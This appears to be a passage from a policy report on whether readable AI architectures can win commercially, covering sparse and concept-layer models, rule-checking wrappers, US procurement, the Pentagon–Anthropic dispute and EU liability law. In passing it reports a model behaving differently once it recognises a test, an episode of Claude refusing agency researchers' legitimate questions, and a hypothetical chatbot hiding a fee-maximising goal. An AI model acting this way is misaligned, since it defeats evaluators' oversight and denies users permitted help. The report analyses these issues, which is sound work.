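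Madsen and colleagues report that named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the size of the scores. In the example, the equivalent figure is 2.7 out of 3.0, or 90%. It would still be 90% if the unnamed concepts contributed 2.0 and the named ones only 0.7, although a person could then read much less of the score. The names are also imperfect, averaging 3.77 out of 5 when a language model judged how well each concept's strongest tokens matched its name.

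In a forum post also called *Steerling-8B*, a critic objects that Guide Labs trained the model to make its concepts match the labels, which could make it look interpretable even if the named concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, because a named concept that adds 1.8 to a score does raise it. But the sum covers only the final step. The billions of weights that determine whether "missed payments" activates are as opaque as in any other model, and they might have activated it in response to the applicant's postcode.

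Tracing an output to training data is weaker still. The system looks for training passages that resemble the output, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance doesn't show which passages caused the output.

The performance penalty is hard to measure from the company's benchmark results. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3, with an average of about 58. Some gaps were wider, such as on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it scored 46.4 and Meta's LLaMA 3 8B scored 65.4. However, the company says the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training, so the concept layer is not the only possible explanation for the lower scores.

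Comparing the same network with and without the layer is a fairer test. Madsen and colleagues did this with smaller models and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's if the list of concepts stayed the same. This is encouraging, but their extrapolation to larger models is shaky. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that very large models would predict text better with the layer than without it. The researchers suspect that the smallest models performed unusually badly because the concept library was too big for them, which would make the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

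Steerling-8B is also far from the frontier. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, about 130 times as much.

### Replacing switches with multiplication

Tensor-network transformers, the design that Smith prefers, have the smallest estimated penalty. A typical unit in an ordinary network works like a switch, as in the collision-avoidance networks, and its effect depends on whether it is on. A bilinear layer removes the switch and multiplies two weighted sums instead. For example, with two inputs a unit might compute

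$$(x_1 + 2x_2)(3x_1 - x_2) = 3x_1^2 + 5x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2$$

The coefficients on the right are the same for every input, so a researcher can learn from the weights alone how each pair of inputs interacts. According to *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, a conference paper, such layers still perform competitively.

But an exact formula is not necessarily readable. A layer with 2,000 inputs has about two million coefficients for each output. Each added layer multiplies the previous layer's products together, so after twelve layers the formula can contain terms that multiply 4,096 inputs. Researchers need a way to find meaningful parts in such a formula. Smith admits that nobody has good definitions of the basic pieces, such as features or circuits, and he expects that constraints to make them readable could reduce efficiency.

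In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, he trained language models with 500 million parameters on web text and found that the tensor version needed about 4% more data to reach the same accuracy. Allowing for various caveats, he estimates that the design could be anywhere from 15% worse, measured by running time, to 10% better.

In the earlier decision model, a developer with a general profit of 100 would accept a penalty of up to 5% of that profit. If that developer spent 60 a year on computing, a 15% increase would cost 9, which is too much, while a 4% increase would cost 2.4. The 4% increase might therefore be small enough for a frontier developer to accept. At present, though, the developer would get a model that is easier to analyse mathematically but that a bank still could not read.

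| Design | What people can read | Largest scale | Measured or estimated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Complete circuits for simple tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computing |
| Concept layer (Steerling-8B) | Named concepts behind each token, at the last step only | 8 billion parameters | About 10% below the average of similar-sized models, which had more training |
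| Tensor-network transformer | Exact formulas, without agreed meaningful parts | 500 million parameters | Between 15% worse and 10% better |

### Readable concepts are not a readable goal

None of these designs stores an explicit objective. A route planner does, for example if it minimises

$$\text{minutes} + 2 \times \text{tolls in dollars}$$

Anyone can see how the planner values time against money, and a driver who hates tolls can change the 2 to a 5. Training a language model also uses a formula, but it measures how well the model predicts text or how highly its answers score, and the finished model doesn't contain it. Whatever goals the model pursues are implicit in its weights, even if many of those weights are zero or its concepts are labeled.

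Suppose a bank's chatbot has accidentally learned to push customers towards expensive mortgages. A concept layer might accurately show "interest rates", "monthly payments" and "reassuring tone" as the chatbot writes, but the goal would appear only as a pattern in its loan recommendations over thousands of conversations. A reviewer could use the concepts to look for that pattern, but could not read "maximise the bank's fees" directly from the model. Guide Labs has a category of labels for alignment, but these describe what a passage of text expresses, not the model's goals.

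Gao and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow range of text, such as text that involves deception or goal-seeking. This could help people understand how an existing model pursues goals, but it is only a proposal. The distinction matters less to a lender, who needs the reasons for a single refusal, than to people who worry about the goals frontier models pursue.

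### What Amodei's commercial argument favours

Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, partly to persuade competitors to invest in interpretability. He hopes it will give Anthropic a commercial advantage by winning over buyers who stay away because developers can't put limits on the mistakes an opaque model might make. He tells rivals who don't want Anthropic to have this advantage that they should invest too.

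The argument gives developers a reason to explain their models but not to prefer a readable architecture. If his "brain scan" satisfied a bank, the developer would win the contract without making the chatbot worse for everyone else, whereas a new architecture would put general sales at risk.

Amodei's examples all involve analysing models. Anthropic's researchers have identified over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and have traced simple chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates "Texas" and then "Austin". In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using these tools.

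Analysing a model after training may not be good enough for the customers Amodei has in mind. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million identified would be at most 3% of them. An explanation based on that 3% could leave out the factor that mattered most in a loan decision. Madsen and colleagues make a broader objection to explaining a model after training. A tool may show that information about an applicant's age is present inside the network without showing that the network used it. They therefore think developers must train the explanation and the model together. If a regulator required this, the commercial incentive Amodei describes would start to favour new architectures. However, regulators in medicine and banking mostly accept evidence about performance, and a lender can already meet its legal duty to explain loan decisions by letting a scorecard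 make them.

Developers' work since then fits this. In its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability tools to find internal signals associated with the model recognising a test. When researchers suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This was useful work, but on an ordinary end-to-end model. OpenAI released its sparse models and the code for studying them for research use. No frontier developer is known to have built its main product on any of the three designs. Anthropic's target of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 also concerns analysis.

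There are some signs of commercial interest. *Interpretable AI*, a Deloitte web page about a report it produced with Anthropic, presents interpretability as a requirement for regulated industries in the Middle East. Aleksei Minin, a director at Deloitte, says clients increasingly ask for proof of why a model works that they can show to auditors, regulators and Sharia committees. Both companies would profit from this demand, so their claims are weak evidence of its strength. Minin also describes tools that use generative AI as an interface between people and better-defined machine-learning systems, which he considers more reliable and transparent than generative AI alone. Customers who buy such tools get a system they can inspect without asking for the chatbot itself to be inspectable.

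### Checking the answer instead of the model

Amazon sells a more direct substitute. Its Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, compare a language model's answers with a customer's written rules. Suppose a bank's mortgage policy states that nobody may borrow more than 80% of a home's value without both mortgage insurance and a clean payment record for the past two years. The check works like this:

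1. The bank uploads the policy, and a language model turns it into variables and formulas. With *r* for the loan as a share of the home's value and *m* for the number of missed payments, the rule becomes

$$\text{eligible} \Rightarrow \big(r \le 0.8\big) \lor \big(\text{insured} \land m = 0\big)$$

2. Someone at the bank reviews the formulas and corrects them.
3. A customer tells the chatbot that she has insurance, missed one payment last year and wants to borrow $270,000 for a $300,000 home. The chatbot replies that she is eligible.
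4. Language models translate this exchange into *r* = 0.9, insured, *m* = 1 and the claim "eligible".
5. A logic solver looks for any way in which the rule, the facts and the claim could all be true. There is none, so the software reports the answer as invalid, and the bank can block it or ask the chatbot to try again.

To prove an answer right, the solver does the reverse and shows that the answer could not be false if the rule and the facts are true. The results for three possible answers are:

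| Missed payments | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is eligible | Contradicts the policy |
| 1 | She is not eligible | Proved from the policy |
| 0 | She is eligible | Consistent, but not proved |

The last answer is still unproved because the rule only covers who must be refused, and the bank may have other requirements, such as a minimum income.

The solver is as strict as the proofs about small flight networks, but it proves something about a sentence, not about the network that wrote it. The proof also depends on the translation. If a customer writes "I was late, not unable to pay", a language model has to decide whether that counts as a missed payment. Amazon reduces translation errors by comparing several translations and flagging disagreements, and advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. Even at 99%, a bank that checked a million answers a year would get about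 10,000 wrong verdicts. The software also can't check whether the customer's facts are true, and it doesn't assess anything the rules don't cover, such as whether the loan is a good idea for her.

A proof also doesn't supply the reasons that Regulation B requires, because an answer can agree with the policy even if the chatbot based it on the customer's surname. As with the scorecard, the bank can let the formulas make the decision and use the chatbot only to collect the facts and explain the result. But then the readable part of the system is a short list of rules that the bank wrote itself.

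This makes the checks attractive to banks but of little help to people who want readable frontier models. The checks are a wrapper (depth 3) and can work with models from different developers, so a bank can replace its chatbot and keep its rules. As the checks improve, a developer can serve more of a regulated market with its ordinary model, so it would accept a smaller penalty for an inspectable one. The checks work best on questions with clear written rules, such as eligibility, refunds and leave. A hospital has no such rules for checking whether a chatbot has read a patient's history sensibly. A readable general model would be most valuable there, if somebody could build one.

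## Do government purchasing and liability reach frontier developers?

Purchasing rules and liability law both reach frontier developers, but neither is known to have pushed a developer towards a readable architecture. American agencies have bargained over permitted uses, political neutrality and data. In Europe, an injured person will soon be able to claim damages directly from the company that supplied the model inside a faulty product. Liability may prove the stronger influence because it also covers products for the general public, although it doesn't clearly favour readable designs.

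### From the hospital to the developer

Suppose a software firm rents a language model from a frontier developer, uses it to build an assistant that summarises patients' records, and sells the assistant to a hospital. The assistant leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is badly hurt.

The hospital has no contract with the developer, but it can make demands of the software firm, which can pass them on. If the hospital wants to use the same version of the model for a year, the firm has to get the developer to commit to keeping that version available. A small firm has little bargaining power, and developers' standard terms usually cap their liability. If the firm pays the developer $200,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees, the firm can't recover at least $1.8 million of a $2 million award against it from the developer.

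Legislators can require a developer to give information to companies that build on its model, and courts can order it to pay damages, regardless of its customers' bargaining power. A government buying AI for its own use has much more bargaining power than a hospital, and the United States has been using that power since 2025.

### What American agencies ask for

The table shows what federal buyers have asked for. GSA is the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the government.

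| Buyer's demand | Terms of use | Outputs | Data and security | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | Vendor shares its usage policy | Truthful and politically neutral | No new demand | None, and agencies should avoid asking for weights |
| GSA draft clause, March 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | The same, and no refusals under the vendor's own policies | No training on government data | None, and no duty to retrain a model that refuses |
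| GSA revised draft, June 2026 | The contract's purposes only | Truthful and politically neutral | No training on government data | None, and vendors can keep weights secret |
| Pentagon, from autumn 2025 | All lawful uses | Complaints about past refusals | Complaint that the vendor could alter the model | None |

The White House budget office, OMB, sets the general rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. In April 2025 it issued a new memorandum on each, replacing the previous administration's versions (Department of Energy, 2026). The memorandum on buying tells agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. This affects how developers train general models only by keeping some data out.

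In December 2025 OMB's director told agencies to require in new contracts that language models be truthful when users ask for facts and that they be politically neutral (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies must also request the developer's usage policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. For sensitive uses they may ask for more, including the hidden instructions that steer the model, the results of bias tests and an account of any training that affects accuracy.

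Agencies often have to make these requests through a reseller, and Vought acknowledges that what they can learn will then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as weights. But he tells them to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation.

The neutrality rule is the most likely of these demands to change a general model. A developer could comply by giving the model special instructions for government customers, which would be a wrapper, or by changing how it trains the model it sells to everyone, which would count as depth 1 even though the model would be no easier to read. Anthropic described in November 2025 how it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, but a company with customers of every political persuasion has reasons to do that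 without the rule.

GSA's first draft was more intrusive. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have barred a system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it expressly did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. The contractor would also have been responsible for the developer's compliance, even if the developer had signed nothing.

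Another provision of the draft, the closest it comes to inspection, would require a system that reasons, searches or acts in several steps to summarise those steps, explain why it passed a task to one model instead of another, and link to the sources it used. An official could check the links, but the summary of the reasoning is weaker evidence, as is any account a model gives of itself.

The draft would also have made spillover harder. The government would have had exclusive use of any model a vendor customised for it, unless an official agreed otherwise in writing. If a developer had been paid to make a readable version of its chatbot for an agency, it could not have sold that version to a hospital without permission.

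After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft limits the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and lets vendors keep source code, weights and trade secrets private. The draft also assigns duties to four kinds of company, including the developer that trained the model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that these duties must pass down the whole supply chain, including to companies that are not party to the main contract. GSA had apparently not issued a final clause by November.

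The June draft would therefore reach frontier developers more reliably than the March one but require less of them. GSA settled for evidence about a model's behaviour, much as bank supervisors accept that a vendor may withhold its code.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a powerful buyer trying to change a frontier developer's terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national security customers. The usage policy for Claude Gov allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used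 the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide the service.

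Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On 4 March, the day the company received the designation letter, a senior official was still emailing its chief executive about contract wording, telling him they were "very close".

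Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results:

- **California, 27 August.** The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. It also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, which Anthropic was not. The court issued a permanent injunction.
- **Washington, 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), that law refers to risks from "any person", and the majority concluded that a supplier could pose one without hostile intent.

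The second ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

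A government can put more of a developer's revenue at risk than its own contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. But Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because the designation also affected what the Pentagon's contractors could buy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the earlier decision model, a government that controls its suppliers' purchases can make the niche *R* much larger than its own budget. The threat still did not make Anthropic drop the two restrictions.

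The Pentagon did not use this pressure to obtain a readable model, although opacity came up in both cases. In a memorandum, the Pentagon complained that it would have to operate a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

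If Claude had contained an explicit objective, officials could perhaps have checked for hidden restrictions themselves. But they didn't ask Anthropic for one, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other vendors. Before deploying Claude, the department and its cloud providers tested it with realistic prompts and compared its answers with those of people and other baselines. A bank might use similar evidence to validate a model. The department wanted a model that would carry out any lawful task, so a readable model that refused some tasks would still have been unsuitable.

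The appeals court's reasoning could reach further into a developer's work than the contract did. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It cited an episode in which Claude refused researchers' questions at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court had found that, in the same episode, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic quickly helped fix the problem.

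National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could use the law against other American vendors whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Developers might respond by training government models to refuse less. They already have separate government versions, so their consumer models could stay the same. A future administration might try to treat a model's opacity as a supply chain risk, but it would have to exclude every frontier model.

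### Documents that a developer must supply

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that want to build on it, regardless of either side's bargaining power. The firm with the record-summarising assistant can expect to learn which tasks the model is meant for, which uses the developer prohibits, how much text the model can process at once, and what kinds of data it was trained on. The documentation must be good enough for the firm to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties. Developers of most free, open-source models are exempt.

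The Act's list of required information includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, but the developer only has to describe the architecture. Knowing that the model is a transformer with a certain number of parameters would not help the firm find out why the assistant dropped the allergy.

Developers must give regulators more detail on request, including their main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". A developer can answer with the formula it used in training, which doesn't require the finished model to contain a readable goal.

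Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose products count as high-risk will eventually need written agreements with their suppliers too, though the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk products.

Success in regulated markets can also bring a model under stricter rules. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act presumes a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Hospitals and banks count towards this total. High market impact is one criterion for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reports. A developer can meet these duties with an end-to-end model.

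### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It will apply to products that companies put on the market after that date, so no court has yet ruled on an AI system under it.

Liability under the Directive is strict, so the injured patient doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She must show that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

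The patient can claim from the software firm as the manufacturer, and from the maker of a defective component if that component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, and it can be a digital service that the product needs to work, so a language model that the firm rents over the internet probably qualifies. The model's developer can't use its contract with the firm to limit what it owes the patient, although the two companies can share the cost.

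The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the firm's design. It could show, for example, that the model handled the whole record correctly but the firm's software had cut off the page listing allergies. It might also point to a policy that prohibits medical uses, but this would be less persuasive if it knew that hospitals were using its model, because a court also considers reasonably foreseeable uses.

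The rules on proof matter most for opaque systems. They work roughly like this:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer or the firm to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.
2. If a defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
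3. Even after disclosure, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or its cause. If she can show that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it.
4. The defendants can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works. The patient might show that the allergy was in her record, that the summary omitted it, and that the assistant had made the same mistake with other patients. The companies would then have to offer another explanation.

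The Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the woman whose loan application the bank rejected couldn't use it. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. Among regulated uses, the new law therefore matters most for hospitals and aircraft. It also matters for general chatbots that harm their users.

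### The position in American courts

American courts apply no general presumption in a claimant's favour when a product is too complex to understand. The claimant usually has to prove negligence or a defect, although pre-trial disclosure can give her lawyers a great deal of internal evidence. The law varies by state. California, for example, no longer lets a company that developed or used an AI system argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

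Liability claims have begun to reach the companies behind the models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and let her also sue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective. A November notice from Crowell & Moring shows that Character.AI has since gone into bankruptcy. The bankruptcy illustrates why claimants might prefer to sue the model's supplier, which may be the only company in the chain with enough money to pay damages.

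Vendors can also face some discrimination claims. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen candidates. Workday's software is specialised, but the same argument might one day apply to the developer of a general model that ranks applicants.

In the United States, liability law could influence model architecture through claims about alternative designs. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If a readable model did the same job equally well, she could present it as the alternative. The three-line rule list that Rudin compared with COMPAS shows how this might work for a narrow prediction tool. A claimant suing over a general chatbot could not do the same, because no readable model has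 similar ability.

Kierans and colleagues discuss a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because the boats lacked working radios. Most tugs had none, but the court considered radios a reasonable precaution, given how little they cost compared with the cargo. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula. It is careless to omit a precaution if

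$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss.

If one summary in 100,000 causes an injury valued at $2 million, the expected loss is $20 per summary. A readable model that halved the risk would be worth up to $10 more per summary. A sparse model would cost $1 to $10 per answer by the earlier estimate, so a hospital could reasonably pay for one if it existed at the necessary scale. A student's homework question involves almost no expected loss, so the same test would not require a readable chatbot. Negligence law therefore also tends towards two tiers.

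A court would also look for cheaper precautions. The software firm could copy the allergy list from the record into every summary at almost no cost, without relying on the language model. If the firm had overlooked that option, a court could find it negligent without considering the model's architecture.

### Does liability reward readable models?

One argument for inspectable designs is that developers can find and fix faults before anyone gets hurt, and so pay less in damages. But a readable model could also give claimants evidence. A patient's lawyers would have a much easier case if they could see that the model assigned no importance to allergies than if they had only several billion unexplained weights.

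Which effect is larger depends on the rules of proof. In an invented example, the developer discussed earlier, with a general profit of 100, has an opaque end-to-end chatbot that causes 10 units of harm a year, while a readable one would cause 5. Claimants can prove 20% of the harm from the opaque model and 60% of the harm from the readable one. A strong presumption raises the share they can prove for the opaque model to 60% as well.

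| | End-to-end model | Readable model | Saved by being readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages without a presumption | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | −1 |
| Damages with a presumption | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 3 |

Without the presumption, the safer model costs its developer more. With it, the readable model saves 3. If *S* is this saving, the developer prefers one readable product to two product lines when

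$$pG < F + S$$

The 5% limit from the earlier example falls to 4% without the presumption and rises to 8% with it. The 7% figure from the comparison with the wrapper shifts by the same amounts, to 6% or 10%, so the second product line still sets the limit.

Higher damages for harm to ordinary users would make the developer more willing to rebuild its chatbot, unlike growth in a regulated niche, because the rebuild would reduce the damages it owes on its general product. Liability is therefore the more promising route to depth 1, at least in theory.

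The result depends heavily on the assumption that readability halves the harm. If readability prevented no harm, the developer would pay 6 either way under the presumption and would have no reason to switch. The presumption only removes the advantage that opacity gives a defendant, so to have a reason to switch, the developer must still expect that reading the model will prevent injuries. Nobody has shown that it does for a large general model.

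Readability can also help defendants. A developer might show that its model had represented the allergy correctly and that the software firm's code lost that information afterwards. But a log of the model's inputs and outputs could often show the same thing, and logging needs only a wrapper around the model, which costs far less than a new architecture.

Existing advice on reducing liability concentrates on such records. Kierans and colleagues argue that a developer that documents its risk decisions and follows recognised standards, even voluntary ones, can more easily show a court that it acted reasonably. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. They also suggest certifying AI developers in return for a cap on damages, as the United States has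 capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. A government could require a readable design for certification, but Kierans and colleagues recommend better documentation, outside audits and human oversight.

### Rules aimed at frontier developers

Some recent rules apply directly to frontier developers, rather than reaching them through demands from hospitals, agencies or injured users. These rules mostly regulate how a company manages risk.

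California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The report must describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require the model to be interpretable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to lead its enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring.

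Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests its safety plan promised and acted on the results without understanding the model's weights. Audits might create some demand for readable designs if auditors had to certify that a model had no hidden objectives, since outside tests are weak evidence of that. But auditors would probably turn first to tools for analysing existing models, as developers have done.

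The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on supervising themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and its reported terms don't cover how the companies design their models.

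## Would developers move to places with weaker rules?

Frontier developers could leave places with strict rules, but so far they have mostly stayed and released some products there late or not at all. Moving would do little to help them avoid the kind of rules that hospitals and banks face, because those rules apply where a product is sold or used, not where its developer is based. Governments have made concessions more visibly than companies have moved. The EU, for example, has postponed much of its AI Act.

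### Four ways to avoid a rule

Suppose the EU let hospitals use record-summarising assistants only if people could read the underlying model. No such rule exists, but an American developer that didn't want to comply would have four options.

| Response | Example | What the EU rule would still cover |
|---|---|---|
| Move the company or its researchers | The developer closes its Paris laboratory and hires in Texas | Everything it sells for use in European hospitals |
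| Train elsewhere and sell in | It trains the model in Texas, and European hospitals use it over the internet | The same sales, though perhaps not the training |
| Withhold the product | It sells the assistant everywhere except the EU | Nothing, because no European hospital has it |
| Release the weights | Anyone can download the model and run it | Hospitals that use the model, but in practice not every copy |

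The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, so a hospital in Lyon couldn't avoid the Act by having a company in Texas summarize its records. A company with no offices or customers in Europe might ignore a fine, but frontier developers have both.

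The second option can still get around rules about training. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence. European readers could see snippets, although scanning the books in Europe might have broken copyright law there.

The rules for AI developers may have a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. The Act's preamble says it doesn't matter where the training took place, but a preamble can't create a duty by itself.

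Developers would find it harder to avoid a rule about architecture by moving. A model used in Lyon has the same architecture it had when it was trained in Texas, so a European regulator could ask to examine it. The regulator would find it much harder to check what data the company used in Texas or whether anyone supervised the training, so rules about data or supervision give developers more reason to move training elsewhere.

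When a developer releases a model's weights, people can run the model without dealing with the developer. Under the AI Act, a software firm that builds a high-risk product on a downloaded model becomes responsible for that product, so a hospital that bought it would still have a supplier that must comply. But a doctor who ran the model on a laptop would be hard to find. Most open models come from American and Chinese laboratories. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority restricted the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but Italians could still download the company's models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that once open models catch up with proprietary ones, people can run them without the developer's safeguards.

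Meta combined the last two responses. Its licence for Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models from 2024, gave companies and individuals based in the EU no rights to the versions that handle images. Europeans could still use products that others built with those versions. The licence gave Meta some legal protection but couldn't stop anyone from copying the files.

### Did environmental rules drive factories abroad?

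Economists have studied relocation most thoroughly for pollution. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules raise costs and push dirty industries towards countries with weaker rules. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed studies of the effects of such rules. It found short-run losses of trade, jobs and factories, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but the losses were small compared with general trends in production.

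Four of the results they report show how much the size of the effect varies:

| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| US manufacturing industries, 1977–1986 | 1% more spending on pollution control went with 0.4% more net imports from Mexico and 0.6% more from Canada |
| Trade among 42 countries in 62 sectors, 1996–2011 | A 10% wider gap in energy prices raised imports by 0.2% |
| Foreign investment in US states, 1977–1994 | 10% higher relative pollution-control costs went with 0.79% less investment in manufacturing and 1.98% less in chemicals |
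| Counties in New York State, 1980–1990 | Strictly regulated counties attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants |

The third result implies that a state that would otherwise attract $1 billion of foreign investment in chemicals would lose about $20 million. The New York result is far larger, probably because a factory owner can move to the next county and keep the same workers, suppliers and customers. An earlier study comparing whole states found no systematic effect on where companies built new plants. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that studies of smaller areas find stronger effects because other conditions vary less within them. If so, a developer would be more likely to move to another American state than to another continent.

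AI companies are easier to move than chemical plants in some ways and harder in others. Studies that average across industries understate the effect of regulation on the most mobile ones. A developer can copy its weights to another country in minutes, but training is harder to move. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes advanced model development and large-scale computing as concentrated in a small number of countries, so a developer that wants both weaker rules and enough computing has few places to go.

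Whether developers would move also depends on how much the rules cost them. In 2005 the average American manufacturing plant spent about 0.4% of its turnover on complying with environmental rules, and plants in the dirtiest industries spent about 1%. A rule that forced developers to use today's weight-sparse models, which need at least 100 times as much computing, would cost far more. Studies of how companies respond to small costs can't show how they would respond to one that large.

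Governments may also have prevented some companies from moving by softening their rules in advance. The EU's carbon market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, with insignificant or positive effects on companies' economic results, according to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*. But the EU also gave many companies free permits to pollute. Few factories left, perhaps partly because the rule was mild for those most likely to leave.

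Environmental rules led companies to invent cleaner technology, which gives some hope that regulation will improve inspectable AI. But Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that the benefits of these inventions did not seem large enough to cover what the rules cost the regulated companies. A developer that expected the same from a rule on readable models would still resist it.

### Medical devices reach America first

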